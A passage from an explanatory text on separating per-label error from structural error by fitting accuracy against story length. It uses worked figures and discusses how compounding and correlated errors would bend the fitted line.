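which is a straight line when plotted against the number of labels. The slope gives the label error rate, and the point where the line meets the vertical axis gives the structural error rate. If 62% of five-label stories and 48% of ten-label stories were right, for example, e would be about 5% and s about 20%.

Structural errors that become more likely with each link would make the slope steeper, so the researchers would also have to check the labels separately. If the slope implied an error rate of 8% per step and the check found that 5% of labels were wrong, structural errors would account for the remaining 3% or so. Correlated label errors would instead flatten the line as stories got longer. The experiment would need stories of at least three lengths to detect this curve, because a straight line fits any two points.
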